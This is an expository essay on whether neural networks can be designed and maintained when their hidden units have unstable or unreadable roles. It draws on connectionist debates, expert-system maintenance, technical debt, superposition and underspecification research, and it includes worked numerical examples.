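# Maintaining and interpreting neural networks whose internal elements are unstable or unreadable

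## Connectionist systems, their internal elements, and what maintenance requires

A connectionist system, or neural network, is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. It stores its knowledge in those weights, which are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Since about 1990, critics have objected that engineers cannot design, understand or repair a connectionist system as they do other machines, because its inner parts have no fixed or readable meaning. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote about the opacity of such systems. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what the inner parts are and what a maintainer needs to do with them.

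### A network small enough to check by hand

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) set out the basic vocabulary, which has changed little since. Each unit has a numerical activation, and each connection has a numerical weight. One unit's influence on the next is its activation times the weight of the connection between them. Input units hold an encoding of the problem, and output units hold the answer. Between them there may be layers of hidden units, which represent neither. The weights play the role of the program in a conventional computer.

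Take an invented network that estimates the wear on a bearing from two readings, load and speed. It has two hidden units, A and B. Each one adds up its inputs times their weights, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$a = \max\left(0, \sum_m w_m x_m\right)$$

This is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) gives as a typical choice. Let A have a weight of 0.5 on both load and speed, and let B have a weight of 1 on load and −1 on speed. The output unit adds A and B, each with a weight of 1.

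With a load of 1 and a speed of 2, A outputs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. B's sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so B outputs 0. The estimate is 1.5, which is 0.5 too low if the measured wear was 2.

Training uses a procedure called backpropagation, which works backwards from that error to calculate how half the squared error would change if each weight alone changed slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight from A to the output rises from 1 to 1.075, A's weight on load rises to 0.55 and its weight on speed rises to 0.6. B output zero in this case, so the weights into and out of it stay the same. When the network runs the same case again, A outputs 1.75 and the estimate is about 1.88, which removes about three quarters of the original error.

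The correction also unintentionally changed the estimate for a load of 2 and a speed of 1 from 2.5 to about 2.83. If 2.5 was right, the correction has made a correct estimate wrong.

In a network this size, one can still say what the hidden units do. A started out tracking the average of the two readings, and B tracks how far load exceeds speed. Nobody assigned them these roles, since training data specify only the inputs and the desired outputs. In a network with many layers and millions of units, it is very hard to work out what each unit does, even though every number can be inspected. Duede argues from this difficulty that, while the input and output values plainly stand for things in the world (a height in centimetres, say), the available evidence does not warrant a general belief that the hidden units and weights each do so too. Duede grants that opacity does not prove that they don't.

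Most current language models have an architecture called the transformer. It first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Every layer then adds two updates to that vector. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which is a small network much like the bearing example, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

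$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is what arrives from the layer below and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention update. (They leave out a rescaling step.) The running vector goes by the name of the residual stream. Because layers add to it and do not overwrite it, its value at any depth is the initial vector plus everything that every component has contributed so far. For a maintainer this means that many components write into the same $d$ numbers.

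### One unit per item, or a pattern over many

The simplest way to store items in a set of units is to give each item its own unit. Four units then hold four drinks: tea, coffee, milk, water. Remove the tea unit and tea is gone, while the other three are untouched. In a distributed representation each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Four on-off units now have sixteen patterns between them, and removing one unit damages a little of many items and deletes none cleanly. (Networks can go further still, into superposition, where they store more features than they have units.)

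In a 1984 debate, Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist and critic of connectionism, proposed a way to find out what happens to a concept in such a coding. Subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee should leave the representation of coffee. Smolensky carried out the subtraction on an imagined set of features.

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
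|---|---|---|---|
| Brown liquid with flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The right-hand column describes coffee as it appears in a cup, where it takes the shape of the cup's inside and touches porcelain. Starting from a tree with coffee would presumably leave berries instead, with no liquid, heat or burnt smell. Smolensky concludes that the coffee patterns from different contexts share only a family resemblance. They overlap enough for the network to treat them in similar ways, which is roughly what a conventional program achieves by using the same symbol each time. Some features, such as the contact between liquid and porcelain, belong to the combination of coffee and cup rather than to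 either alone.

Smolensky's coffee example is a thought experiment. He chose the features by hand, called the coding crude, and said that real features would lie below the level of everyday concepts, so the example cannot show how much the coffee pattern varies in any actual network. It does show how a system could handle coffee competently without having a single part that an engineer could remove and label "coffee".

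### Unreadable and unstable

Critics tend to treat two complaints about a network's internal elements as one. The first is that an element is unreadable, meaning nobody can say in human terms what it stands for. The second is that it is unstable, meaning that what it stands for changes.

An element can be unstable or unreadable without being both. Every feature in the table of coffee features is readable, yet the coffee pattern changes with its surroundings. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network reuses consistently but that have no natural human description, and an element coding for one of those would be stable but unreadable. Better translation would help with an unreadable element. Unstable elements need a different remedy, because even a correct label can go out of date or turn out to have been correct only for the cases someone happened to examine.

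"Stable" itself needs splitting, because people use it for at least four things:

- Stability across contexts: the element plays the same role whatever surrounds it. Smolensky's coffee pattern fails this test, since coffee in a cup and coffee on a tree give different patterns in the same network.
- Stability over time: the element keeps its role as training continues. If later data pushed B's weights in the bearing network from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1, B would start to respond when speed exceeds load, the opposite of its old job.
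- Stability across training runs: the same role turns up in the same place when engineers train the network again from a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights). Swap A and B together with all their connections and the bearing network gives exactly the same estimates, so nothing in the task decides which unit ends up with which job.
- Stability across methods of analysis: two ways of looking at one unchanged network find the same element. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that other structures for refusal may exist alongside it, in which case a second method could come back with one of those.

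None of these guarantees the others. For example, a network that nobody retrains keeps the same weights over time, but its patterns for coffee may still vary from one sentence to the next.

### What a maintainer has to do

Maintaining a system means locating faults, changing individual parts, predicting side effects, checking for regressions (faults that an update introduces into something that worked before), replacing components, and handing the system to someone else. The natural comparison is with the rule-based expert system, a program whose knowledge consists of if-then rules that people wrote. The best-documented case is MYCIN, which researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. One of its rules, in paraphrase, is that if the culture came from blood and the organism is a gram-negative, anaerobic rod that probably entered through the gut, there is strong evidence (0.9)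 that the organism is bacteroides.

MYCIN had an explanation facility which, according to the project's own account in *Knowledge Engineering*, was meant to let experts follow a faulty line of reasoning well enough to correct the rules behind it. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, offered guided debugging, and *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* reports that it had enough built-in knowledge of how MYCIN applied its rules to track down the error. The specialists never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely. It helped that the rules were legible, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* records that medical experts could examine and criticise them without difficulty. In connectionist systems, Smolensky conceded, one cannot in general attribute a failure to any single component of the system's state, and he counted it a central achievement of training procedures that they solve this problem of assigning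 blame. They do solve it in a way, although the three weights that changed to repair one error in the bearing network were not themselves the fault.

To change one part of MYCIN, an engineer typed a rule in near-English. The program translated the rule into its internal code, then back into English for the engineer to approve. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the designers intended each rule to be a chunk of knowledge that people could use, understand or modify independently of the rest. This was too optimistic, because some experts wanted to see similar rules before adding a new one, mostly because they could not otherwise judge how much certainty to assign it. Sometimes they also had to know how the program would use the rule.

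Side effects occur when rules interact. EMYCIN, the general framework that came out of MYCIN, compared each new or edited rule with the existing rules about the same quantity, and reported any that contradicted it or made it redundant. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, proposed a more general method for the rules that turned astronomers' observing requests into scheduling parameters. Keeping the rules for one goal in one file made problems easier to find, but a newcomer still could not see what else a new rule might affect. Their method draws an arrow from one rule to another whenever an action of the first matches a condition of the second. The number of arrows divided by $n^2$, for $n$ rules, measures how strongly the rules are connected. At a value of 1, any rule could interfere with any other. In their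 worked example, adding one rule to six could directly affect four of them, and the diagram shows which four. They had not yet built the tool, and the method finds only possible effects, regardless of the data. It does produce a short list of rules to check, whereas the same diagram for a fully connected neural network would have an arrow from every unit to every unit in the next layer, and so would rule out very little.

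To catch regressions, the MYCIN team kept an indexed library of old cases and ran many of them overnight after a change. The system recorded every difference in its advice, and in the morning an engineer checked whether any of the differences were harmful. This procedure doesn't depend on readable rules, so engineers could also use it on a neural network.

Developers could replace single facts or a whole body of knowledge. In DENDRAL, an earlier chemistry program, the atomic weight of carbon was written into the program's code, which someone had to rewrite whenever a new element or isotope came up. Moving such facts into tables made new ones trivial to add. EMYCIN separated a whole body of knowledge from the reasoning machinery in the same way. Developers kept the machinery, supplied new rules, and built systems for other areas of medicine and for engineering.

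Rule-based systems can also be hard to hand over. The Hubble system went into operation in December 1985, and eight months later its designer passed it to a colleague with limited prior exposure to the project. Lindenmayer and colleagues wrote their paper because of the trouble this causes. Part of the trouble is that a rule can be readable without including the reasons for it. MYCIN's rules mixed definitions, causal claims and rough heuristics in one format. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that writing down the structure, strategy and supporting knowledge behind such rules makes a system easier to understand and modify.

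Size made all of this worse. XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to configure its machines, grew over seven years to 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. Soloway (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that the system performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change. DEC developed a new rule language, hoping to make XCON's successor easier to maintain. A fair comparison sets neural networks against rule bases like XCON's as well as against MYCIN's rules read one at a time.

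## The objection that such systems cannot be properly designed or maintained

XCON's engineers struggled with 6,200 rules, but they could at least open a rule and read it. Critics of connectionist systems say that the people who maintain them lack even that starting point. The critics rarely set out the whole argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To design or repair a system soundly, engineers need parts whose roles they know.
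2. Each part must keep its role while engineers change other parts.
3. The units and weights of a connectionist system have no known roles, and whatever roles they do have shift when other parts change.
4. Therefore engineers cannot soundly design or repair a connectionist system.

A mechanic who replaces a worn brake pad relies on both requirements. She knows the pad slows the wheel, which is how she found the fault, and she expects it to keep slowing the wheel after someone changes the headlights.

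### Knowledge locked in the weights

Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, called opacity the most serious limitation of connectionist networks, meaning that nothing outside a network can access the knowledge in its numerical coefficients. By "outside" he often meant another part of the same machine. For example, if one network recognises chairs and a separate program plans how to stack them, the network may have learned a good deal about legs and seats, but the planner receives only the answer "chair".

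Minsky argued that opacity also hinders learning, because it is hard to assign credit for a success or form a new hypothesis when nobody formulated the old one. A programmer who has written a rule that chairs have four legs can revise it after seeing a three-legged chair, but a network has no such statement to revise. Minsky wanted to be able to trace an error to a mistaken idea, and backpropagation can trace it only to weights.

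He inferred that homogeneous networks, meaning ones with little built-in structure, would stop improving beyond some size. He didn't say what size, and he conceded that the limit might be high enough for most purposes. The networks behind today's language models are far larger than any he could have examined, and they have kept improving as they grew. This is imperfect evidence against him, because they aren't quite the networks he was describing. Transformers are designed with separate attention and perceptron modules that do different work. Still, the limit on growth is the weakest part of his case, though the problems with access and credit don't depend on it.

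Minsky's remedy was localisation. He wanted some mechanism to counter the build-up of many weak connections and favour simpler, more separate internal structures. He pictured a mind as a collection of small agencies, densely connected inside and sparsely connected to one another. Managing agencies would work from summaries of what their subordinates do. One agency might learn a rough model of another mostly from its behaviour, and the model could be partly wrong as long as it was useful often enough. Designers would assemble ready-made learning modules and spend most of their effort on the connections between them.

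This still leaves much inside each module opaque, and Minsky accepted that. He observed that people constantly make decisions by adding up evidence, and that analysing how they do it often wouldn't be worthwhile, even if they could. In his picture of the mind, most agents use other agents without knowing how those work. He objected to systems that are opaque at every level, so he would presumably have rejected the conclusion that engineers cannot soundly build anything out of opaque parts.

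### Building and checking by parts

Engineers call a system compositional when they can understand it from what its parts mean and how they fit together, without looking inside the parts. A programmer who calls a sorting routine needs to know only that it returns the list in order. Others can test the routine separately or replace it with a faster one.

Boiten is a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University who spent twenty years on the mathematical verification of software. In an article for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, he argues that large neural networks have almost exactly the opposite property, emergent behaviour. A precise formula gives each unit's output, but the formulas and the pattern of connections do little to explain what the whole network does.

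If Boiten is right, engineers cannot build a neural network in pieces or verify the pieces separately. They also lack intermediate models, which describe a system at levels between its purpose and its code. For example, a team writing a prescribing program might start from the requirement that no patient receives two conflicting drugs, design a table of conflicts and a check before each prescription, and then write the code, comparing each stage with the one before. Boiten finds no such stages in a neural network, so engineers can only test the finished system, and their tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

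Repairs have the same problem. Boiten writes that fixes made by retraining are not localised and that regression testing is not possible, so new errors are likely and hard to discover. The claim about regression testing is too strong, because engineers can rerun old cases after retraining, as the MYCIN team did overnight, and one stored case would have exposed the new error in the bearing network. But Boiten has a point about the cases nobody stored. An engineer who edits the tax routine in a well-divided program has some reason to believe that the login page still works, whereas after retraining a network she has no comparable reason to trust the behaviour she didn't test.

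He also claims that the entire system takes part in every computation, so engineers cannot meaningfully measure how much of it their tests have covered. This isn't strictly true either, since unit B in the bearing network contributed nothing to the estimate that training corrected. Engineers could record which units each test activates, but they would learn little about whether B is working correctly unless they knew what B was for.

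Boiten concludes that professionals should keep current systems out of any serious application. He accepts networks as components of limited scope, where the larger system can reliably detect and manage their errors, and for uses such as weather prediction, where people already expect probabilities. He also thinks hybrids should be possible, for instance by coupling a network to conventional data retrieval or theorem proving. He would love to see compositional neural networks, though developing them looks hard to him. In the limited-scope case, an engineer can state the role of the network as a whole even though she can't state the role of any unit in it, which is close to what Minsky wanted from his agencies.

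### One new input, every old weight

Minsky and Boiten worry mostly that nobody knows the roles of a network's internal elements, while Sculley, Holt and colleagues, writing as engineers at Google, are more concerned that these roles change. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), they argue that machine learning systems in general are quick to build but expensive to maintain. Their principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything", or CACE. If engineers add an input, remove one, or change the range of values it takes, the weights on all the other inputs may change. Changing the learning settings, the selection of data or the point at which training stops may have the same effect.

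The effect appears even in a model with no hidden units. Suppose a model estimates the wear on a bearing as one weight times load plus another weight times speed. Engineers choose the two weights that minimize the total squared error over three measured bearings. Later they add a temperature sensor and fit the model again.

| Bearing | Load | Speed | Temperature | Measured wear | Estimate without temperature | Estimate with temperature |
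|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The two fitted models are:

$$\text{before: } 2 \times \text{load} + 3 \times \text{speed}$$

$$\text{after: } 1 \times \text{load} + 1 \times \text{speed} + 1 \times \text{temperature}$$

The weight on load has halved and the weight on speed has dropped by two thirds, although nobody touched either input. The reason is that temperature partly follows the other two readings. Across these bearings, the best estimate of temperature from load and speed is load plus twice speed. Without a sensor, the old model had credited temperature's effect to the inputs that went along with it. If $c$ is the new weight on temperature, and $p_i$ is the weight on input $i$ in that best estimate of temperature, then

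$$w_i^{\text{old}} = w_i^{\text{new}} + c\,p_i$$

For load this gives 2 = 1 + 1 × 1, and for speed 3 = 1 + 1 × 2.

Anyone can read the weights before and after the change, but if an engineer left a note that each extra unit of speed adds 3 to the estimated wear, the note was correct for the old model and is wrong for the new one. The formula also shows that CACE fails if temperature is unrelated to load and speed, because both values of $p_i$ are then zero and the old weights stay the same. Sculley and colleagues argue that inputs are never really independent. This is probably true of most real data, but when inputs are nearly independent, the changes may be too small to matter.

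The new model is also better on all three bearings. Changing the weights does harm only if something relies on the old ones, and Sculley and colleagues give reasons to expect that something will. A model may have learned to compensate for a badly calibrated input, so its predictions get worse when another team corrects the calibration without announcing it. Other systems may also be using the model's output without its owners knowing.

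Sculley and colleagues propose fairly ordinary remedies. A team can freeze a copy of an input until it has vetted the new version, at the risk of working with stale data. It can monitor predictions separately for different slices of the data. It can also train several models in isolation and combine their outputs, although improving one model may make the combination worse if its remaining errors become more strongly correlated with those of the others. All this costs money, and Sculley and colleagues call it technical debt, meaning a continuing cost that teams take on in order to move quickly. Saying that such systems are expensive to maintain is a much weaker criticism than saying that nobody can maintain them.

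### Explaining a mind and repairing a machine

Psychologists use connectionist networks to model human abilities such as reading and memory, and some have made a similar complaint. They doubt that a working network explains anything. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that researchers should not regard networks as theories, or even as simulations of theories, though networks may help them develop theories.

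Green states the problem most fully in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* In Mendel's genetics, each gene was included because it accounted for a particular trait. A rule-based model of grammar includes the rule ATTACH-NOUN because without it the model would fail to attach nouns to noun phrases. Green then asks why a network contains unit 123. The likely answer is that there's no particular reason, and that the network would do about as well without it.

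Green imagines a historian who trains a network on past uprisings. Its inputs describe the economy, public morale and political ideas of the time, its outputs describe what happened, and it has 72 hidden units in between. The simulation works very well, but Green argues that the historian has learned very little about revolution, because the hidden units don't correspond to leaders, parties or anything else the historian could name. He would learn something only if he could interpret what goes on inside the network.

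Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that Green had misidentified the theory, which scientists express in terms of what networks do as wholes. His example is Plaut and Shallice's work on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which patients confuse words that look alike and words with related meanings. Plaut and Shallice varied the architecture and training of an earlier network model and found that these hardly affected the characteristic errors it made after damage. What seemed to matter was that word meanings formed stable attractors, patterns of activity that the network settles into from nearby patterns. If so, the network has helped to explain the disorder even though unit 123 remains unexplained.

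Goldsmith's reply is effective against the scientific version of the objection, at least where researchers have done this kind of analysis. It is much less useful to an engineer. Knowing about attractors may explain why damaged networks confuse certain words, but it won't show her which weights to change when a healthy network misreads one word. A unit that the network can do without is a problem for a scientist who wants every part of a theory to help explain something, but an engineer might be glad of it, since the system will survive its loss. We can therefore infer very little about whether anyone can maintain networks from whether they make good theories of the mind.

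### How well ordinary software meets the standard

Parts of conventional programs often have names but no known roles, contrary to what the engineering version of the objection assumes. Suppose a shop's program stores a price in a variable called price_with_tax. An engineer moves the tax calculation to another file and forgets to rename the variable, which now holds the price without tax. The variable's role has changed because of an edit elsewhere in the program, and anyone who trusts its name will make mistakes.

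*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends this argument with a textbook diagram. In the diagram, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks transparent, but it no longer does if its labels are replaced with random strings, even though the mathematics is unchanged. The hard part is finding out what each node corresponds to in the world, and labelling a node only asserts an answer without showing that it is correct.

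Minsky had noticed something similar in logic. The condition that at least two of A, B, C and D are true can be written in a standard logical form as "A and B, or A and C, or A and D, or B and C, or B and D, or C and D". Each piece is easy to read, but the formula no longer expresses the idea of counting to two. He also warned that as a large rule-based system grows, each new rule is more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways.

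In the comments, one reader of the post thought its title too strong, because a model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one with 5,000, even if models with a trillion and a quadrillion are equally impossible to understand. Another argued that the trouble comes from learning, because people who build a model by hand choose what each node means, while any large model learned from data comes without labels. A third cited the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software as systems that are too complex for any one person to understand but still far more interpretable than learned neural models.

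The objectors seem right that a large difference remains. An engineer who suspects that the variable name price_with_tax is wrong can find and read every line that sets the variable, then correct the name. A hidden unit has no descriptive name to check, and the only account of how it gets its value may be thousands of weights. But the comparison does show that engineers can work with parts whose roles they can discover and recheck with reasonable effort, and that they have never needed those roles to be known in advance and permanent.

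### Doing without fixed meanings

A more radical answer is that the elements don't need meanings of their own. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher at the University of Stellenbosch, defended it in his 1998 book *Complexity and Postmodernism*. In *On Paul Cilliers' Approach to Complexity*, Van Der Merwe (2021) quotes him as holding that a node is significant only because of the pattern of weighted connections between it and other nodes, which means that no single weight stands for anything.

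Cilliers drew on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its meaning from how it differs from other words, and on the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who added that these differences never settle. For example, a speaker who learns the word "tepid" may start to use "warm" for a slightly narrower range of temperatures, which is not a fault in the language. Cilliers similarly saw the changing roles of a neural network's components as a strength, and he thought neural networks cope better with contradictory information than rule-based systems do.

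Cilliers's account of how a system can work without fixed parts is at least coherent, but it is less reassuring to people who have to repair one. If a unit's significance consists in its connections, then retraining changes that significance because it changes the connections. Cilliers agrees with the critics about what the elements are like and disagrees only about whether it matters.

Cilliers's *Rules and Complex Systems* distinguishes complicated things from complex ones. A jumbo jet is complicated, but its parts stand in fixed, well-defined relations, so engineers can take it apart and put it back together. Brains and languages are complex, and taking them apart destroys what was interesting about them. Cilliers remarks that "No one would fly in a jumbo jet with emergent properties," and Boiten holds much the same view of putting neural networks to serious use.

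Cilliers did not, however, count the networks of his own day as complex. They had specific functions, inputs and outputs, and he saw no reason why someone couldn't reduce them to a system of rules, even if the work was tedious. Spurrett (1999), reviewing the book, had already pointed out that his old laptop was merely complicated by Cilliers's standard, yet it could run a simulated neural network, which was supposed to be complex. Whether a system counts as complex therefore seems to depend on the level at which one describes it. The same applies to maintenance, since an engineer can debug the program that runs a network by conventional means and still have no idea how to correct what the network has learned.

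Van Der Merwe argues that preferring networks is inconsistent with Cilliers's own view of models. Cilliers held that every model of a complex system leaves something out and depends on a particular perspective, so no model is objectively correct. He also held that connectionist models capture complex systems better than rule-based ones. Van Der Merwe objects that this ranking is justified only if at least one judgement about models does not depend on perspective. Cilliers might reply that networks are merely the best models by present standards, but Van Der Merwe thinks physics would then be better than astrology only by current convention.

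The dilemma is a problem for anyone who recommends networks for Cilliers's reasons. It does not challenge his description of nodes and weights, but an engineer could accept that description and still prefer rules for every system that has to be repairable.

### The premises that survive

The first two premises are too strong as worded. Engineers can work with variables whose names are wrong and with routines they have never read, but they need a way to find out, with reasonable effort, which part to change and what else the change will affect. A part's role can also change, as long as someone can tell when it has. These weaker requirements still hold for ordinary software, and Cilliers gives no reason to drop them for a system that people have to repair.

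The premise about units and weights also holds for now, though it rests mostly on general arguments and small examples. Researchers can measure how far roles shift in trained networks.

The conclusion is harder to defend, because it extends a claim about units and weights to the whole system. Minsky's agencies and Boiten's limited components are larger parts whose roles an engineer can state. Goldsmith's attractors describe a network's behaviour without assigning a role to any single unit. Engineers may also be able to justify some designs and repairs by how a system behaves, without reading its parts. If Cilliers was right that practical networks reduce to rules, the parts that training leaves unreadable need not stay unreadable.

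## Why the role of a unit is hard to read and does not stay fixed

A unit in a neural network is hard to read when it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In image-recognition networks, some units respond to only one feature, a property the network encodes, such as a curve facing left. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write that such units seem to be rare in large language models. They attribute this to superposition, the storage of more features than there are units, and they tested this explanation in networks small enough to analyse completely.

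### Three features in two units

Suppose a network has to store three features in two units. Each feature gets its own direction, the pair of activations the units take when only that feature is present. The three directions below have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

These units can output negative numbers, and the entries in a transformer's residual stream can also be negative. When several features are present, the two activations are the sum of those features' rows. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's row and adds the results, which gives the dot product. The dot product of a row with itself is 1, and with either of the other rows it is −0.5.

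If only feature 1 is present, the three readouts are (1, −0.5, −0.5). A ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros and leaves (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readouts are (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the ReLU leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0), which shows the right two features but at half their proper strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and every readout is zero.

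Neither unit represents only one feature. Unit 1 responds to all three features, and an activation of −0.5 could mean feature 2 or feature 3. Unit 2 responds to features 2 and 3 in opposite directions. An engineer who wants to remove feature 1 might switch off unit 1, because that unit responds more strongly to feature 1 than to the others. Feature 1 then disappears, but the readouts for features 2 and 3 also fall from 1 to 0.75.

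### When sharing units pays

Elhage and colleagues explain why training would produce such an arrangement by weighing two costs. For equally important features and a readout without a ReLU, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is roughly

$$L \approx \sum_i \left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \left(W_i \cdot W_j\right)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference between features that overlap. Giving features 1 and 2 a unit each and dropping feature 3 costs 1. The triangle leaves nothing out, but it has six overlaps (counting each pair in both directions) of 0.25 each, which cost 1.5. So without a ReLU the network does better to drop a feature. With a ReLU, negative interference costs nothing as long as only one feature is present at a time, and the triangle's cost falls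 to zero.

How often features coincide then decides the matter. Say each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability $p$, independently of the others. A network that drops feature 3 makes an expected squared error of $p$. The triangle makes an error of 0.5 when two features coincide and 3 when all three do, so its expected error is

$$0.5 \times 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

At $p = 0.1$ the triangle's error is about 0.017, compared with 0.1 for dropping a feature. At $p = 0.8$ it is about 1.7, compared with 0.8. The two errors are equal when $p$ is just under 0.46, so superposition is a good way to store features only when they are rare.

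Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and gave each its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature produces a positive readout of about 0.31 for the features next to it. A ReLU alone doesn't remove this readout, but it can if the network first subtracts a small constant.

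As a feature's importance or rarity varied, it could switch abruptly from having no representation to sharing a dimension, or from sharing a dimension to having its own. If large networks behave similarly, a modest change in the training data could alter which features share units.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very uncertain how much of their toy-model results would carry over to real networks, and the evidence for superposition in real language models is largely indirect. Language has very many rare features (few words refer to Martin Luther King, for instance), and the units of language models do respond to mixtures of unrelated features, as superposition predicts. Later toy experiments clarify the conditions for superposition more than whether it occurs in real models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained small networks on 1,000 features and found that the more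 frequent ones tended to be better represented, and that weight decay, a training setting that controls the size of the weights, changed the degree of superposition. Barez and colleagues, writing in 2026, still list superposition among the core hypotheses of their field.

Maintenance depends a good deal on a further hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, that a feature's meaning doesn't depend on which other features are present. If that is right, the network does have parts with steady roles across contexts, but they are directions rather than units. Smolensky's coffee example suggests the opposite, since the coffee pattern itself changes with its surroundings. The dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. "Cat" and "car" look like features and "cat plus car" looks like a mixture, but Elhage and colleagues could find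 no fully satisfactory principle behind this distinction. They admit that their working definition, a property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated unit, is slightly circular.

### The same network in a different order

Even a perfectly readable unit may turn up somewhere else when engineers train the network again. Swapping units A and B in the bearing network, along with their connections, left every estimate unchanged, and the same holds for any reordering of a hidden layer. If $U$ holds the weights into the layer and $V$ the weights out of it, then

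$$V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ux) = (VP^{-1})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(PUx)$$

for any reordering $P$, because the ReLU treats each unit separately. A layer of 80 units, the number in NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, has 80! possible orders, or about $7 \times 10^{118}$. The random starting weights largely settle which of them a network ends up with.

Engineers could mix the entries of a transformer's residual stream together, not just reorder them, because no ReLU acts on them directly. If they also undid the mixing in the weights that read the entries, the network would behave identically. In the triangle example, rotating all three directions by 90 degrees leaves every dot product unchanged, but unit 2 now responds to all three features and unit 1 to only two. Elhage and colleagues conclude that looking at single entries of such a vector makes little sense.

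Reordering makes notes on individual units unreliable, because a remark about unit 12 may apply to unit 57 after retraining. But this form of instability is fairly mild, since the two networks compute the same function and an engineer could in principle match their units by comparing what each unit responds to.

### Networks that score alike and behave differently

Retraining can also produce a network that computes something different. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images. They then tested the copies on heavily corrupted versions of the images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

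| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

On pixelated images the copies differed from one another about 24 times as much as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Any two copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Reordering a network's units does not change its answers, so the copies must have learned different things.

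D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic model in which the number of infections initially grows at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how many days an infection lasts. Early data determine only this difference. The pairs $\beta = 0.3$, $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$, $D = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the standard equations put the peak at about 30% of the population infected for the first pair and under 5% for the second. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts, so the parameters can differ between training runs even though both have a plain meaning.

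The problem also appeared in systems closer to practical use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) for all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration for the new one. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test, but the correlation between their judgements about occupations and the share of women employed in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

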